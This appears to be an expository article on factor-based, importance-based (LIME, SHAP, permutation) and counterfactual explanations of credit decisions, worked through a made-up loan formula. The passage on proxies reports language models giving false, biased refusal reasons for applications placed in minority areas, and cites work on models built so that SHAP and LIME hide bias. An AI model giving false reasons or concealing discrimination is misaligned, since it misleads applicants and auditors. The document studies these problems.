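# Factor-based, importance-based and counterfactual explanations of AI decisions, and how they differ from forms of presentation

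## Background: a loan decision and the terms needed to explain it

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, in terms a person can follow, of how a computer model got from the information it had about a case to the result it produced. Banks, insurers and employers use such models to decide about individual people, and those people often want a reason, above all when the answer is no. Suppose that Ana asks a bank for a loan of 15,000 dollars. The bank runs her details through a model, refuses the loan, and Ana asks why. The bank could give her any of these:

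- a factor-based explanation, which names the pieces of information the model considered: "We took into account your income, the size of the loan, your missed payments and your address."
- an importance-based explanation, which ranks those pieces of information or gives each a number for how much it counted: "Your missed payments counted most against you, and your income came second."
- a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input under which the decision would have been different: "If you had missed no payments, you would have got the loan."

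All of these are true and concern the same refusal, but they give different information. Ana cannot tell from the list of factors whether her address hurt her or made no difference. The ranking shows that the missed payments were the main reason, but not whether a clean record would have been enough for approval. The counterfactual does show this, but it leaves out her income.

The division into factors, factor importance and counterfactuals follows the conditions of an experiment on loan refusals by Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, *There Is Not Enough Information* (2022). Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, had proposed a similar division in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They proposed that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced or determined the output. The questions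 it might answer included what the main factors were and whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. They wanted the main factors listed, "ideally ordered by significance", so they treated the plain list and the ranked list as a weaker and a stronger version of one answer. It is better to keep the two separate, because a bank can list the factors just by knowing what its model takes in, but to rank them it has to measure how much each one counted, and different ways of measuring this do not always agree.

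Other types of explanation exist. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) also tested explanations that described the most similar past case. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, covers rules that list a few feature values that keep the prediction the same even if the other values change.

### The loan model

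A model, in the sense that matters here, is a procedure that takes in information about a case and returns a result. Engineers usually obtain one by training, which means that an algorithm adjusts the procedure until its results fit a large number of past cases. Each piece of information that the model receives is a feature; "factor" is the everyday word for the same thing. The model of Ana's bank is a made-up one with four features, and it fits on two lines:

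> score = 30 + income − loan − 8 × missed payments,
> and 5 points less if the address is in a flagged district and the loan exceeds 25

Income and loan are in thousands of dollars. The score is the number that comes out. The bank approves every application that scores 50 or more and refuses the others, so 50 is the threshold, and the yes or no that follows from comparing the score with the threshold is the decision. Ana's application looks like this beside that of a second person, the reference applicant, who stands for an ordinary case:

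| | Income | Loan | Missed payments | Address | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 50 | 20 | 1 | not flagged | 52 | approved |
| Ana | 40 | 15 | 3 | flagged | 31 | refused |

The reference applicant gets 30 + 50 − 20 − 8 = 52, and Ana gets 30 + 40 − 15 − 24 = 31. Ana lives in a flagged district, but her loan is below 25, so the 5-point deduction does not apply to her.

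Without that deduction, a change in any feature would move the score by the same amount whatever the other features were. The deduction makes the effect of the address depend on the size of the loan. Two people who ask for 26 and differ only in their district end up 5 points apart, while two people who ask for 25 and differ only in their district get the same score. Statisticians call this an interaction, and models that learn from real data usually contain many. An applicant or a regulator would hope that an explanation reveals this kind of rule.

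Saying which factor "counted most" requires a comparison, so the example includes a reference applicant. Three missed payments count against Ana relative to someone who has fewer, and comparing her with a different person could change the ranking. The bank ranked missed payments first and income second by comparing Ana with the reference applicant, whose values are called the reference values. The counterfactual doesn't need this kind of comparison, and anyone can check it by putting zero missed payments into the formula, which gives 30 + 40 − 15 = 55, above the threshold.

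Models in actual use seldom allow such a check. For *Explanation Navigator*, a study of how people read explanations, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on the six most informative of the 23 features in a standard set of home-credit data. The network scored each applicant's likelihood of approval, with an accuracy of 73 per cent. Even with a network this small, nobody could read the reasons for a score off its internal numbers, as one can with the formula above. Researchers therefore apply separate explanation methods to such models. Many of these methods change the inputs, observe how the output changes and summarise the result, without examining the model's internals. The summary may be wrong or only roughly right. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does, whether or not anybody finds it convincing. The bank's formula above is simple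 enough for a reader to test any explanation of it for faithfulness by hand.

### Score and decision

Programmers separate the score from the decision, though the two are easy to confuse because an applicant usually hears only about the decision. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the widely used programming library scikit-learn, compares the two steps to estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library returns a yes when the estimated probability is above 0.5, but this threshold is only a convention that the user can change.

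The scikit-learn example *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses 1,000 German credit records to show how much the choice of threshold matters. Its model estimates the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk. Accepting a bad risk costs the lender five times as much, on average, as turning away a good one. The developers searched for the threshold that kept the total cost lowest and moved it from the default of 0.5 to 0.03, which cut the cost on the test records from 209 units to 143. The model itself did not change, so an applicant with the same estimated risk of 10 per cent would count as a good risk under the default threshold and a bad one under the tuned threshold.

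Likewise, if Ana's bank raised its threshold to 55, it would refuse the reference applicant, although her score of 52 and every term of the formula would stay the same. "Why is my score so low?" and "why did you refuse me?" are therefore different questions. Importance methods mostly divide up the score, while a counterfactual about a refusal concerns the decision and so depends on the lender's threshold as well as the model.

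### Local and global explanations

A local explanation is about one decision, and a global explanation is about the model's behaviour over many cases. "Ana's missed payments counted most against her" is local. "Each missed payment lowers the score by 8 points" is global, since it holds for every applicant. A global statement can be correct without settling an individual case. For example, an address can lower the score in the bank's model, but an applicant from a flagged district who asks for 30 loses 5 points for it, while a neighbour who asks for 20 loses none.

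*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) connects the choice between local and global explanations with who is asking. Developers and auditors mostly want to know how a model behaves in general, whereas people who work with its individual results, or are affected by them, want to know about a particular case. Loan approvals are one of the paper's examples of a decision that calls for a local explanation. The distinction seems right as a rule of thumb, though an applicant who suspects that a bank treats her whole district badly has good reason to want a global explanation.

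Whether an explanation is local or global is separate from its type. Importance-based explanations can be either, and it is not always clear which kind a reader is seeing. Schoeffer and colleagues ranked the eleven features of their loan model by importance for the model as a whole, with credit history first and gender last. Every participant who saw a ranking saw this one, whichever applicant they were reading about. Each counterfactual, however, applied to a single applicant. For example, one man would have got his loan if he had had a co-applicant with an income of at least 800 dollars a month. A reader who sees both explanations together could easily mistake the ranking for a statement about that man.

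### Content and presentation

Everything so far has been about explanation content, the information about the model that an explanation conveys. The presentation form is how that information reaches the reader or listener: as a sentence, a table, a chart, speech or a conversation. One fact about the bank's model is enough to show the difference. Here it is as a sentence:

> Each missed payment lowers the score by 8 points.

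As a row in a table:

| Change in the application | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| One more missed payment | −8 |

And as a bar, with one block for each point lost:

```
One more missed payment   ████████  −8
```

From any of these versions, a person can work out that two more missed payments lower the score by 16 points, but none helps them work out how much income matters. A bank employee who read the sentence aloud over the telephone would convey the same content. People may well understand one version faster than another, or trust it more, but that is a fact about readers, and establishing it takes an experiment.

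Explanations can also have the same form but different content. "Your missed payments counted most against you" and "If you had missed no payments, you would have got the loan" are both short sentences in plain English about missed payments. The first ranks missed payments above the other features, while the second describes an application that Ana never made and what the bank would have done with it.

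An explanation's content is easy to confuse with its form because certain contents usually appear in certain forms, such as importance in bar charts and counterfactuals in sentences. Dhar and colleagues separate what to explain from how to deliver it, and they point out that the numbers from SHAP, a popular importance method, can appear as bar charts, tables or verbal summaries. But when they list the forms of delivery with typical examples, they put SHAP values under "numerical" and counterfactuals under "textual", as if a counterfactual had to be text. It can also be a graphic, which is how Xuan and colleagues presented theirs, next to a chart of feature importance for the same applicant.

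Conversation is also a form of presentation, though it can be mistaken for a fourth type of explanation. Xuan and colleagues also built a chat system in which a language model interprets the user's question and selects an explanation method, which a program then runs on the credit model. If the user asks which features contributed most, the system returns an importance-based explanation. One conversation may deliver several kinds of content, depending on the questions, but the numbers still come from the credit model, as they would in a printed letter.

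Researchers comparing types of explanation have to keep the form constant, or they cannot tell whether participants are reacting to the type or the form. Binns and colleagues noted that the explanations they collected from the literature included text, graphs and bullet points, so they converted them all to plain text before showing them to participants. Schoeffer and colleagues left out graphics for the same reason. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) also separates content from presentation, using one set of labels for the information in an explanation and another for how a system displays it.

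## Factor-based explanations: naming what the model considered

The four factors Ana's bank listed fit in one sentence and need no mathematics, and she can use them straight away to decide which of her records to check. If she has missed no payments, the bank's file is wrong, and she would have got the loan with a correct one. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes American lenders' refusal notices this way, as part of a wider framework that helps consumers act on decisions based on inaccurate data.

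A list of factors can also reveal an input that is absurd or should not have been used. Someone who finds "religion" on the list can object without knowing its weight. If an American lender's scoring system marks an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender has to give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. This example comes from *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notice rules. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace these rules partly to the theory that lenders who must state their grounds are less likely to discriminate, and point out that this works only if the stated grounds are the real ones.

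### Three meanings of "considered"

"We considered your address" can mean any of these:

- The bank supplied the address to the model.
- The model uses the address, in the sense that a different one would change the score of at least some applicants.
- The address made a difference to this applicant.

All three are true of Ana's missed payments. Her address was also an input, and the model uses it, but the district deduction does not apply to loans as small as hers.

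Her neighbour Ben earns 52, has missed no payments and asks for 30. Without the deduction he would score 30 + 52 − 30 = 52 and get the loan, but the deduction lowers his score to 47, so the bank refuses him.

| | Supplied to the model | Changes the score for some applicants | Changed this applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's missed payments | yes | yes | yes |
| Ana's address | yes | yes | no |
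| Ben's address | yes | yes | yes |
| A telephone number, if the bank passed it to the model but the formula had no term for it | yes | no | no |

Of the three explanations that the bank could give Ana for her refusal, only the list of factors mentions her address. An importance score that compares her with the reference applicant is zero for the address, because neither of them borrows more than 25. A counterfactual would also leave it out, because moving house would keep her score at 31. Ana still has reason to care about the address, because it will lower her score by 5 points if she applies for a loan of 30 next year. She may also think it unfair to mark down whole districts, whatever the effect on her own score. The complete formula would tell her more, but a bank that wants to keep its formula secret can still publish the list.

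Some of these claims are also harder to establish than others. The bank can read the inputs off the model's specification. Someone who cannot see the formula has to vary the address across many applications to find out whether the model uses it, and would wrongly conclude that it doesn't if every test application were for 25 or less. Whether a feature made a difference to one person also depends on who that person is compared with. Ana loses nothing for her three missed payments when she is compared with someone who also missed three.

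### How lenders produce the lists

The simplest method is to list the columns of data that the model receives, as specified in its input schema. Every applicant then gets the same list. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, publishes a similar catalogue of the reasons that can accompany its scores. Such a catalogue shows which factors could count against a person, but not which ones did so in a particular case.

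For individual applicants, lenders have long used reason codes, which are numbered statements such as "length of time accounts have been established". They come from a scorecard, a model that awards points for each characteristic and adds them up. *Credit Score Reason Codes*, an article on the consumer site Credit.com, goes through the calculation:

1. For each characteristic, subtract the points that the applicant received from the maximum available.
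2. Sort the characteristics by the number of points lost.
3. Report the top four, and add the number of recent credit inquiries as a fifth if it affected the score without reaching the top four.

Reason codes mark where a person lost points against a perfect score, so almost anyone can get them. According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, people with excellent scores receive them for characteristics on which they fell just short of the maximum. A code alone therefore doesn't show that the factor would lead a lender to refuse a loan.

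The CFPB commentary describes two other baselines: the average points of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average points of all applicants. If we treat the reference applicant as the average, Ana scores 16 points below average on missed payments, 10 below on income and 5 above on loan size, and her address makes no difference. A letter with two reasons would list missed payments and income.

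Even on a simple scorecard, the reason listed first can depend on whether an applicant's points are compared with the maximum or the average. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) prints a full scorecard. On it, an applicant who is using more than 60 per cent of her revolving credit limit and whose last credit inquiry was two months ago gets −13 points for credit use, where the maximum is 8, and −3 for the inquiry, where the maximum is 21. Compared with the maximum, she loses 21 points on credit use and 24 on the inquiry, so the inquiry comes first. But 81 per cent of the people in the data have an equally recent inquiry, and the average score on each characteristic works out at roughly zero. Compared with that average, she is about 13 points down on credit use and only 3 on the inquiry, so credit use comes first.

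Complex machine-learning models have no table of points to read off, so lenders rank the features with an importance method and put the top few in the letter. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes this as common practice, with SHAP or LIME as the importance method. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among groups of related features. The groups with the largest shares become the reasons.

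### The ranking hidden in a short list

Suppose Ana's letter gives "income, missed payments" as the reasons, in alphabetical order. If she knows how the bank chose them, she can infer that each counted against her more than the loan or the address did. If the bank instead puts the most influential factor first, as FICO does, she can also tell which of the two counted more. The letter looks like a plain list of factors, but it also contains information about their importance. A reader who doesn't know that the bank shortened the list may assume that the model considered nothing else.

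*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows how an explanation that leaves out a factor can hurt someone. A person who is told only about her income and debts may change jobs to earn more and be rejected again, because she didn't know that the model also uses how long she has been in her job.

Shortening the list of reasons can also prevent applicants from using it to find errors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower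 the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The CFPB commentary says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. This makes sense if the aim is to direct her attention, but it is not a reason to omit a separate list of all the inputs.

### Different reasons for the same refusal

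A bank's full list of inputs stays the same each time it is drawn up, but a short list of the features that mattered most to a machine-learning model can change. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained model and the same applicants. For one refusal, the first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three features. Another run gave savings, the state of the current account and credit history. SHAP fills in the features it treats as absent with values from a sample of other people's records, and here that sample changed from run to run. With a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the leading feature in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. On the smaller German dataset used in the example, the usual leading feature kept first place about 96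 per cent of the time, so such a complete change is unusual there.

More computing can reduce this kind of noise, but it does not determine whom the applicant should be compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with people who had just passed. When they narrowed this group to the people the model treated as most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32 per cent of refusals. In the most pronounced case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of her credit limit. The broad group used the same share of their credit on average but had fewer late payments, so the leading reason was late payments. The similar applicants had all paid late too but used only 27 per cent of their limits, so the leading reason became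 credit use. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could also replace the trained model with the true risk formula. This changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent of applicants, so the choice of comparison group caused more disagreement than the model's errors.

Importance methods also disagree, though more about how to rank the top features than about which features belong there. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features overall, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found less overlap on the German data, six features out of ten. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared rankings across models of credit card default and found that the strongest and weakest features had stable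 ranks, while the ranks of those in the middle varied. The last features listed in a short letter are thus probably the least stable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that two equally accurate models may reach the same decision from different features, so the choice between them can matter too.

### No weight, direction or threshold

A plain list of factors doesn't show which items hurt Ana, which way each would have to move, or how far. According to the CFPB commentary, American lenders may even write "length of residence" when they mean "too short a period of residence". People surely know the direction for some factors, such as missed payments, but models that learn from data are less predictable. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 dollars whom the model would have approved only if she had earned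 at least 581 dollars less.

They also counted how many lists named at least one feature that the applicant could change, by itself, to get approved. For one model of home-equity credit, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists named none. The methods explain only part of this result. For 59 per cent of the people whom this model refused, no list could have named such a feature, because 22.2 per cent could not have got approval by any change and another 36.8 per cent would have had to change several features together.

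Barocas and colleagues offer a better defence, that a list of main reasons serves as a justification. A person deserves to know what mattered most in the decision even if she can do nothing about it, and advice about what is easy to change might conceal that the decision depended largely on her race. This seems right, but they are defending the list as a statement of the grounds for the decision and conceding that it makes poor advice.

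### Proxies and selective listing

A seemingly innocent feature can act as a proxy for a protected one. If most people in the flagged districts belong to one ethnic minority, Ana's bank penalises that minority even though its model has no entry for ethnicity. Ana can at least ask about the word "address". A proxy is harder to spot when the model pieces the information together from hundreds of features, none of them suspicious alone. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by the research organisation FinRegLab, reports the worry that models may "reverse engineer" race in this way. When FinRegLab tried the traditional remedy of adjusting or dropping a few features, the models became less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better. Checking a list of factors for suspicious names will catch a blatant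 case, but it is weak protection against proxies.

A stated reason can hide the influence of the neighbourhood. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models assess two versions of each mortgage application, one placed in a mostly white area and one in a minority area, and choose reasons for each refusal from a fixed set. Among Georgia applications that one model refused in both versions, it cited credit history for 52.6 per cent of those placed in Black areas and 45.9 per cent of those placed in white areas, although the prompt contained no credit information. An applicant could spot the false reason from the full list of inputs, but not from the refusal letter alone.

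A list of reasons can also mislead when everything in it is true. Compared with the reference applicant, Ben loses 10 points because he wants a larger loan and another 5 through the district rule. A letter with room for one reason would give the size of the loan. That reason is true, and he would get a loan of 25, but he would not learn that someone with the same finances in another district would have got the full 30. A second reason would have been the district rule, since his income and payment record both count in his favour.

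Here the cut alone hides the district, without any bad intent. A bank that wanted to hide it could do so through its choice of the number of reasons, the comparison group or the explanation method. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that chooses, from several available explanations, one that conceals discrimination. A dishonest developer can also design the model so that the explanation method gives misleading results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which biased models produced harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. A duty to publish every input would make the address harder to leave out, though a bank could still hide it under a label such as "application details".

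## Importance-based explanations: how much each factor counted

Importance-based explanations give a number for how much each factor counted, which a plain list of factors lacks. Their proponents point out that one can compute these numbers for any model, however complicated, and use them to compare factors as different as income and address.

Developers can also use the numbers to find faults. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a program to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it had classified one message largely by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.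 The program had learned a quirk of the collection and would have done badly on messages from elsewhere. A list of inputs would not have exposed this, because every word was an input.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature stops carrying information:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on cases whose outcomes are known.
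2. Shuffle one feature among the cases, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and leave the other features alone.
3. Measure the accuracy again. The loss is the feature's importance.

Suppose the bank's model is right about 820 of 1,000 past applicants, but about only 700 after the bank shuffles their missed-payment records among them. Missed payments then have an importance of 12 percentage points. If few people borrow more than 25, shuffling the addresses would change few decisions, so the address would look unimportant even though it decided Ben's case.

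The size of the importance scores depends on how accuracy is measured. In an example from scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, shuffling body mass index worsens a medical model's score by 0.176 on one measure and 873 on another. The features keep roughly the same order in that example, but according to the guide, the order can change, especially when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Loan defaults are usually much rarer than repayments.

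Shuffling can also produce records of impossible people. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had already made the general objection that the model has to produce outputs for cases unlike any it learned from, and a feature may look important only because the model behaves oddly on those cases. The 2026 paper compares three ways of keeping the altered records close to real ones, and these were much better than unrestricted shuffling at identifying the features that had generated the test data.

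Researchers still disagree about what permutation importance measures. Many hold that it measures how informative a feature is by itself, but *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that, in theory, it measures what a feature adds to the others. Suppose the bank also buys a second, less accurate record of missed payments. That record would predict defaults fairly well on its own. But a perfectly trained model that has the better record does not use the worse one, so shuffling it does not reduce the model's accuracy.

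A feature with low importance in one model may still be related to the outcome, and other good models may rely on it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes computing a feature's importance for every model of a given kind that predicts well, and reporting the range.

### LIME

LIME is a local method. To explain Ana's score, it makes many altered copies of her application and runs each through the bank's model. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from Ana's real application. It then looks for the simple model g that comes closest to the bank's model f, which means making this sum as small as possible:

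> sum over all copies z of: weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights are the explanation. For text, the program makes copies with words left out. For numerical data, it can raise or lower the numbers slightly.

If all the copies of Ana's application are for loans of 25 or less, LIME recovers the bank's formula exactly: +1 for each thousand of income, −1 for each thousand borrowed, −8 for each missed payment and 0 for the address. If some copies are for larger loans, those with a flagged address lose 5 points, and LIME will give the address a weight between 0 and −5. The user chooses how much the copies differ from the original, and here that choice determines whether the explanation mentions a rule that had no effect on Ana.

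Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the simple model matches the original model on the altered copies and reporting the result with the explanation. It seems that a lender should do at least this.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP divides the gap between Ana's score and a reference score among her features. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. We start with the reference applicant, switch the features to Ana's values one at a time, and record how far each switch moves the score:

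| Feature switched | From | To | Score afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | | 52 | |
| Income | 50 | 40 | 42 | −10 |
| Loan | 20 | 15 | 47 | +5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 3 | 31 | −16 |
| Address | not flagged | flagged | 31 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −21, which is the gap between 52 and 31. Switching the features in another order would give the same numbers, because no combination of these values includes a loan above 25.

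Ben earns 52, has missed no payments and asks for 30. The effects of his loan and his address depend on which we switch first. If we switch the loan before the address, the loan lowers the score by 10 points and the address then lowers it by 5. If we switch the address first, it has no effect, and the loan then lowers the score by 15. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, which is −12.5 for the loan and −2.5 for the address. With +2 for income and +8 for missed payments, the total is −5, the difference between 52 and his score of 47.

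For a feature i among n features, the formula is:

> φᵢ = sum over all S of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is any set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the score of an application with the person's own values for the features in S and reference values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when we switch feature i after those in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

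Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only way to give each feature one number that meets three conditions. The numbers plus the reference score must equal the model's output. A feature missing from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features, its number must not fall. LIME with its usual weights can break the first and third conditions.

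Four features have 16 combinations of own and reference values, but 30 features have more than a billion, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, fits a weighted sum to the sample, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee chose how much each combination counts in the fit so that the sum's weights approach the Shapley values.

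### Choosing the reference applicant

Nothing in the proof determines whom Ana should be compared with. Here are her contributions against three applicants whom the bank would approve, none of them from a flagged district:

| Compared with | Income | Loan | Missed payments | Address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference: earns 50, asks for 20, missed 1 (score 52) | −10 | +5 | −16 | 0 | −21 |
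| Low earner: earns 30, asks for 10, missed 0 (score 50) | +10 | −5 | −24 | 0 | −19 |
| High earner: earns 70, asks for 20, missed 3 (score 56) | −30 | +5 | 0 | 0 | −25 |

Ana's income hurts her in two of the comparisons and helps her in the third. The rows are all correct because each explains a different gap.

SHAP programs usually compare a case with many others and average the results, which can hide large contributions that cancel out. The contribution of Ana's income, for example, averages exactly zero over the original reference and the low earner. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day contributed only 3 on average, but it contributed more than any other feature in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, sometimes raising the prediction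 and sometimes lowering it.

Merrick and Taly recommend that anyone using Shapley values first state the question, including the comparison, and then choose reference cases to fit it. To explain why a student got a B+, for example, one should compare her work with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's. They applied this to a rejected borrower whose estimated risk of default was 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 after rounding. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, these factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, but anyone who saw only the first would have thought the other three factors irrelevant.

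Stating the comparison gives the numbers a definite meaning, which is a good answer to the objection that they have none. It doesn't settle which comparison a lender should give an applicant.

### What a contribution leaves out

The +5 for Ana's loan means that she asked for less than the reference applicant, which helped. She could easily misread it as meaning that she has nothing to gain by asking for less still, or that a larger loan would help. But a loan of 10 would raise her score from 31 to 36, and a loan of 20 would lower it to 26.

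*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler case. A model has one input, x, and its score is 2 − (x − 1)². The average score in the population is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x contributes +2. Any change in x would lower her score, because 2 is the highest the model can give, but the +2 might lead her to think that a higher x would help even more.

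Averaging over orders loses information too. Ben's address contributes −2.5, but moving to another district would raise his score by the full 5 points to 52, enough to get the loan. Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the score regardless of its value. With values of 10 and 1, the score is 10 and each feature contributes 5. Yet adding 1 to the smaller value would raise the score by 10, while adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 1.

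Ana's contributions would also be the same if the threshold were 30 and the bank had approved her, which is one reason critics say importance doesn't explain decisions.

### Filling in the missing features

A Shapley calculation has to score an applicant with some features "absent", but most models need a value for every feature. The calculation for Ana took the missing values from the reference applicant, and KernelSHAP takes them from other people's records. Both fill the gaps without regard to the features that are present, which Kumar and colleagues call the interventional approach. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using the conditional approach, which fills the gaps only with values typical of people who match the applicant on the features that are present.

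The interventional and conditional approaches can explain the same model very differently. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and 10 per cent are women who don't. The average recommendation is therefore 0.9, and a man who lifts well gets 1, which is 0.1 above the average. The interventional approach attributes all of that difference to his sex. The conditional approach attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, even though the model uses only sex. It does so because all the good lifters are men, so knowing that he lifts well is enough to predict the recommendation.

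Kumar and colleagues see a dilemma here. Giving credit to features the model doesn't use can help by revealing a proxy, but it makes the results depend on which features one includes. Suppose the bank also records late fees, which always match missed payments exactly. Setting aside the district rule, suppose also that the average applicant has the reference values and that the features are otherwise unrelated. The conditional approach would split Ana's −16 into −8 for missed payments and −8 for late fees, so her income, at −10, would become the main reason for her low score. The interventional approach avoids this if the model doesn't use late fees, but it can create the same impossible people as shuffling.

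Defenders have developed variants for both problems. Some estimate more carefully which values go together. Another averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so if missed payments cause the late fees, the missed payments keep the whole −16. Kumar and colleagues object that the answer then depends on how much the user knows, or assumes, about what causes what. This is a real drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one where the causes are as plain as they are here. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values have a clear meaning for models that add up independent features, where each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average.

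### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the trouble with Ana's loan is general. Their theorem covers every method with these two properties:

- It is complete: the contributions add up to the gap between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference cases.
- It is linear: if a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect.

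SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the effects of many small steps from the reference to the case. The theorem also assumes that some reference values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model could be any member of a rich class that includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

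Two imaginary models that score people by income alone show how the proof works:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 45 |
| 40 (Ana) | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 50 (reference) | 50 | 50 |

In both models, income contributes −10 to Ana's score, but a small rise in income would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair always exists, because for any contribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both. If a rule for reading contributions correctly identifies every model like A at least 80 per cent of the time, it also misidentifies some model like B as one like A at least 80 per cent of the time. Without further knowledge about the model, the rule is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

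Income accounts for the whole gap of 10 points in both models, so its contribution is correct. The theorem shows that the effect of a change can't be inferred from the contribution alone, but it exempts linear models. If Ana knew that the effect of her loan was linear and that the reference loan was 20, she could divide her contribution of +5 by the difference of −5 and learn that each further thousand lowers her score by a point.

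Real models can behave like model B. In the study by Cheon and colleagues, a model would have approved one applicant only on a lower income. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. They used the contributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better, probably because those models were close to linear around each case. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

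To fix this, they propose changing the input and observing how the output changes. Suppose we want to know which of ten features affect the output by more than 1 per cent when they change by 5 per cent. They calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to find over 90 per cent of those features, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. This is practical for a bank that owns the model, but much less so for an applicant.

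### Newer methods

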